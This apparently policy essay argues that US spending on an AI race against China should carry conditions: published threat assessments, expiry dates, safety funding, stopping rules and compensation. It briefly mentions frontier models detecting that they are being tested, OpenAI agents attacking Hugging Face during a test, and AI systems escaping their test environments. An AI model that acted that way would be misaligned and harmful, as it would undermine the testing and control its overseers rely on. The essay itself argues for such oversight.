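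The duty to test is harder to apply to general-purpose AI than to weapons, which have an intended job that testers can check. A frontier model has no fixed list of jobs and may detect that it is being tested. Testing before deployment can also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so precautions for frontier models have to begin before training.

The duty not to provoke rivals applies more directly. Regan and Davidovic think rivals may find general-purpose AI threatening, though perhaps less so than AI weapons. If a general-purpose system is supposed to give one state a decisive advantage, rivals will probably fear it more.

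The Senate committee's bill would write much of the duty to test weapons into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and AI could never decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, and the administration wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

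The administration has done worse on the duty not to provoke. NSPM-11 promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which is almost exactly the kind of language that Regan and Davidovic advise against. Chinese scholars pay attention to such documents, and a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis of the memorandum within three weeks.

### The terms of an emergency defence

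Even if spending on an AI race passed every test, the reasons for allowing it would also limit it. A government that claims an emergency should publish its evidence, accept an expiry date, agree in advance when funding will stop, pay for safety as well as capability, and offer to stop racing if its rival does.

Congress could write these terms into the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy, or into the separate acts that provide the money. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its fiscal 2027 authorisation bill by mid-October, but only a committee had approved the Senate's. In early December negotiators were about to release a final text, which may differ from both bills.

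Without a public report, outsiders may be unable to tell when the emergency has ended. A useful report would estimate how far China lags in frontier AI, describe any signs that Beijing is seeking superintelligence, and include the views of analysts who disagree. An agency that does not receive the money should write it.

Current law requires something close to this. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 created an AI Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). By 31 January 2027 the committee must report to Congress on where adversaries' AI is heading, including their pursuit of AGI. But its members are senior defence officials, it has no staff or budget of its own, and at the end of June no public document showed that the Pentagon had set it up. The Senate bill would extend until 2032 the Pentagon's annual report on China's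 military power, which has a public version. NSPM-11 directs the intelligence agencies to study foreign AI and share findings with allies, but does not require them to publish anything.

If emergency funding has an expiry date, officials must show that the emergency still exists to renew it. Ordinary defence appropriations serve this purpose fairly well because Congress votes on them every year, although the Pentagon can usually take two years to commit research money and three for equipment. The AI Arsenal would not face an annual vote because the administration requested all of its money through reconciliation. Most of the defence money in the 2025 reconciliation law remains available until September 2029. Senate rules also make it hard to attach policy conditions to a reconciliation bill, because senators can strike out provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget.

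The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises one-time money for a different reason. The committee wants steady, predictable funding so that companies will invest in new factories. That makes sense for munitions, which a country needs in most circumstances, but spending justified by an emergency should not continue automatically after the emergency ends.

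NSPM-11, which sets the policy of seeking a lasting advantage, has no end date, though it requires agencies to review their AI guidance every year. The Steering Committee, which Congress created to study where advanced AI is heading, closes on 31 December 2027. Unless either changes, the policy will remain in force after the committee closes.

Congress should also decide in advance when funding should stop. Funding could lapse if China fell more than a year behind, for example. It could pause for 90 days if a government-funded system broke out of its test environment, and resume only after independent investigators had explained the failure. The programme should have to meet stricter safety limits as the threat recedes, because a smaller danger justifies less risk.

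NSPM-11 contains no such threshold, and the published summaries of the 2027 bills mention none. According to MeriTalk, the House bill would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents. The Senate bill would create a central record of failures and near misses. These measures would help officials notice a problem but would not require them to stop.

NSPM-11 also directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable an AI system the military relies on. This is sensible in one respect, because soldiers should not lose a vital tool in battle when a supplier changes its mind. But it also stops a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw from withdrawing its model without approval, so the government needs its own stopping rule.

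Bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is working, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. Both bills are still in committee. An advantage of this threshold is that developers can calculate whether they will exceed it before training begins. But GPT-4 probably exceeded it in 2023, so the bills would halt the whole frontier at once rather than after a warning sign.

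Congress often makes the Pentagon meet other kinds of conditions. The Senate bill forbids troop reductions in South Korea and Europe until the secretary certifies that they serve the national interest. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the bill also restricts some officials' travel until they meet specified objectives.

Spending on safety should rise with spending on capability, because a state that endangers others has a duty to reduce the danger. Congress could require one dollar for safety and verification for every four spent on more capable systems. If a tenth of the AI Arsenal, $4.6 billion, went to frontier training, this rule would require $1.15 billion for safety and verification. Since officials could relabel ordinary engineering as safety work, Congress should also hold back some of the training money until outside testers have confirmed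 particular results.

NSPM-11 directs agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable, but leaves Congress to provide the money. The 2027 AI request has no separate item for this research. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that this excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research. A powerful experimental model could easily be exempt on both grounds.

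A state that races only because it fears its rival should be willing to stop when the rival does. Washington could therefore make a standing offer to end race spending if China verifiably ends its own. NSPM-11 makes no such offer, and the word "enduring" suggests that the administration would not want China to accept one. Congress cannot negotiate with Beijing itself, but it could fund inspection tools and make race funding lapse if an agreement takes effect. The Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons, is a good precedent. As Basumallik and colleagues recall, it began as a proposed amendment to a defence authorisation act.

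Congress has moved faster on safer means than on any of these terms. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both chambers have agreed to add three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment to the final defence act. Nvidia says it has stopped selling licensed H200 chips to China. If the new controls become law and work, supporters of race spending will have to show what that spending adds to the controls.

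### Whether the terms tie the government's hands

Supporters can object that these terms would bind the United States while leaving China free. Beijing could wait for the funding to expire or keep its own project just below the thresholds. Published assessments might reveal what American spies know, and companies might not build data centres if their funding could disappear. Congress could also let a vital programme lapse by accident. It often misses its budget deadlines, and Legal 500 said in November that there was a growing risk the Pentagon would have to run on stopgap funding for the whole year.

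Some of these problems have practical solutions. Agencies can publish their conclusions while protecting their sources. Congress can promise a quick vote on renewal and compensate builders for cancelled contracts. It can also apply a lapse only to new training runs, so that soldiers keep the systems they already use. China staying below a threshold is not much of a problem either, because the policy would have worked if Beijing limited its project to keep Americans from resuming theirs.

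Binding rules can also make an offer more credible. Beijing has more reason to trust a law that cuts off the money automatically than a president's promise, although a later Congress could repeal the law.

The harder part of the objection is that AI might improve so abruptly that the United States would lose its lead during even a 90-day pause. But in the example above, funding pauses because a government-funded system has just escaped its test environment. If AI is improving that fast, continuing before anyone understands the failure would be especially dangerous.

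American voters may accept these limits more readily than their government does. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. Poll answers depend on the wording, but officials who favour an unconditional race cannot assume the public has consented to its risks. Trump could veto a separate AI law, but if Congress put the terms in a defence act, he would have to reject the whole act to stop them.

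### Excuse, and what officials would owe

Suppose the government races to build frontier AI anyway, and the fear of China turns out to be mistaken. Officials who had good evidence, weighed the risks properly and looked for safer means would need no excuse, because their decision was right given what they knew. It is harder to judge an official whose fear was reasonable but whose response was not, perhaps because she never asked whether chip controls would be enough. Her fear would partly excuse her, but she would still be to blame for not asking.

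The philosopher Holly Smith discusses a similar failure in her 1983 article "Culpable Ignorance". A doctor blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, unaware of the danger only because he has not kept up with the medical journals. Philosophers disagree about whether he is to blame for the treatment itself or only for neglecting his reading, but he cannot escape all blame by saying he did not know. An official who never commissions an independent estimate of China's intentions, or never tests them with an offer, is in much the same position.

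It is also harder to plead ignorance of a risk after accepting it in writing. In a January memo that Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The memo set out the Pentagon's AI strategy, so "imperfect alignment" may only have meant ordinary errors. But anyone who applied the same reasoning to superintelligence would have knowingly accepted the main danger.

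Blame would also depend on what each person could have found out. A new member of Congress who relied on a misleading classified briefing would have a fairly good excuse. A president who could have ordered a better briefing would have a weaker one, and executives who knowingly exaggerated the threat to win contracts would have none.

A government that has an excuse or a justification for harming people may still owe them compensation. In an example by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He does nothing wrong, but he should still pay the owner for the damage. Under Article 27 of the International Law Commission's rules, a state that successfully pleads necessity may also have to compensate those who suffered losses, and it must resume its obligations when the emergency ends.

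For moderate accidents, governments could copy a rule from space law. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space is liable for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada claimed. The United States could accept the same liability for AI systems it funds, and promise to warn other countries quickly when one escapes.

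Compensation would be useless after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the government has to meet its obligations for that risk in advance. It should tell other countries what risks it is taking, listen to their objections before large training runs, and share what it learns about keeping frontier AI systems under control.
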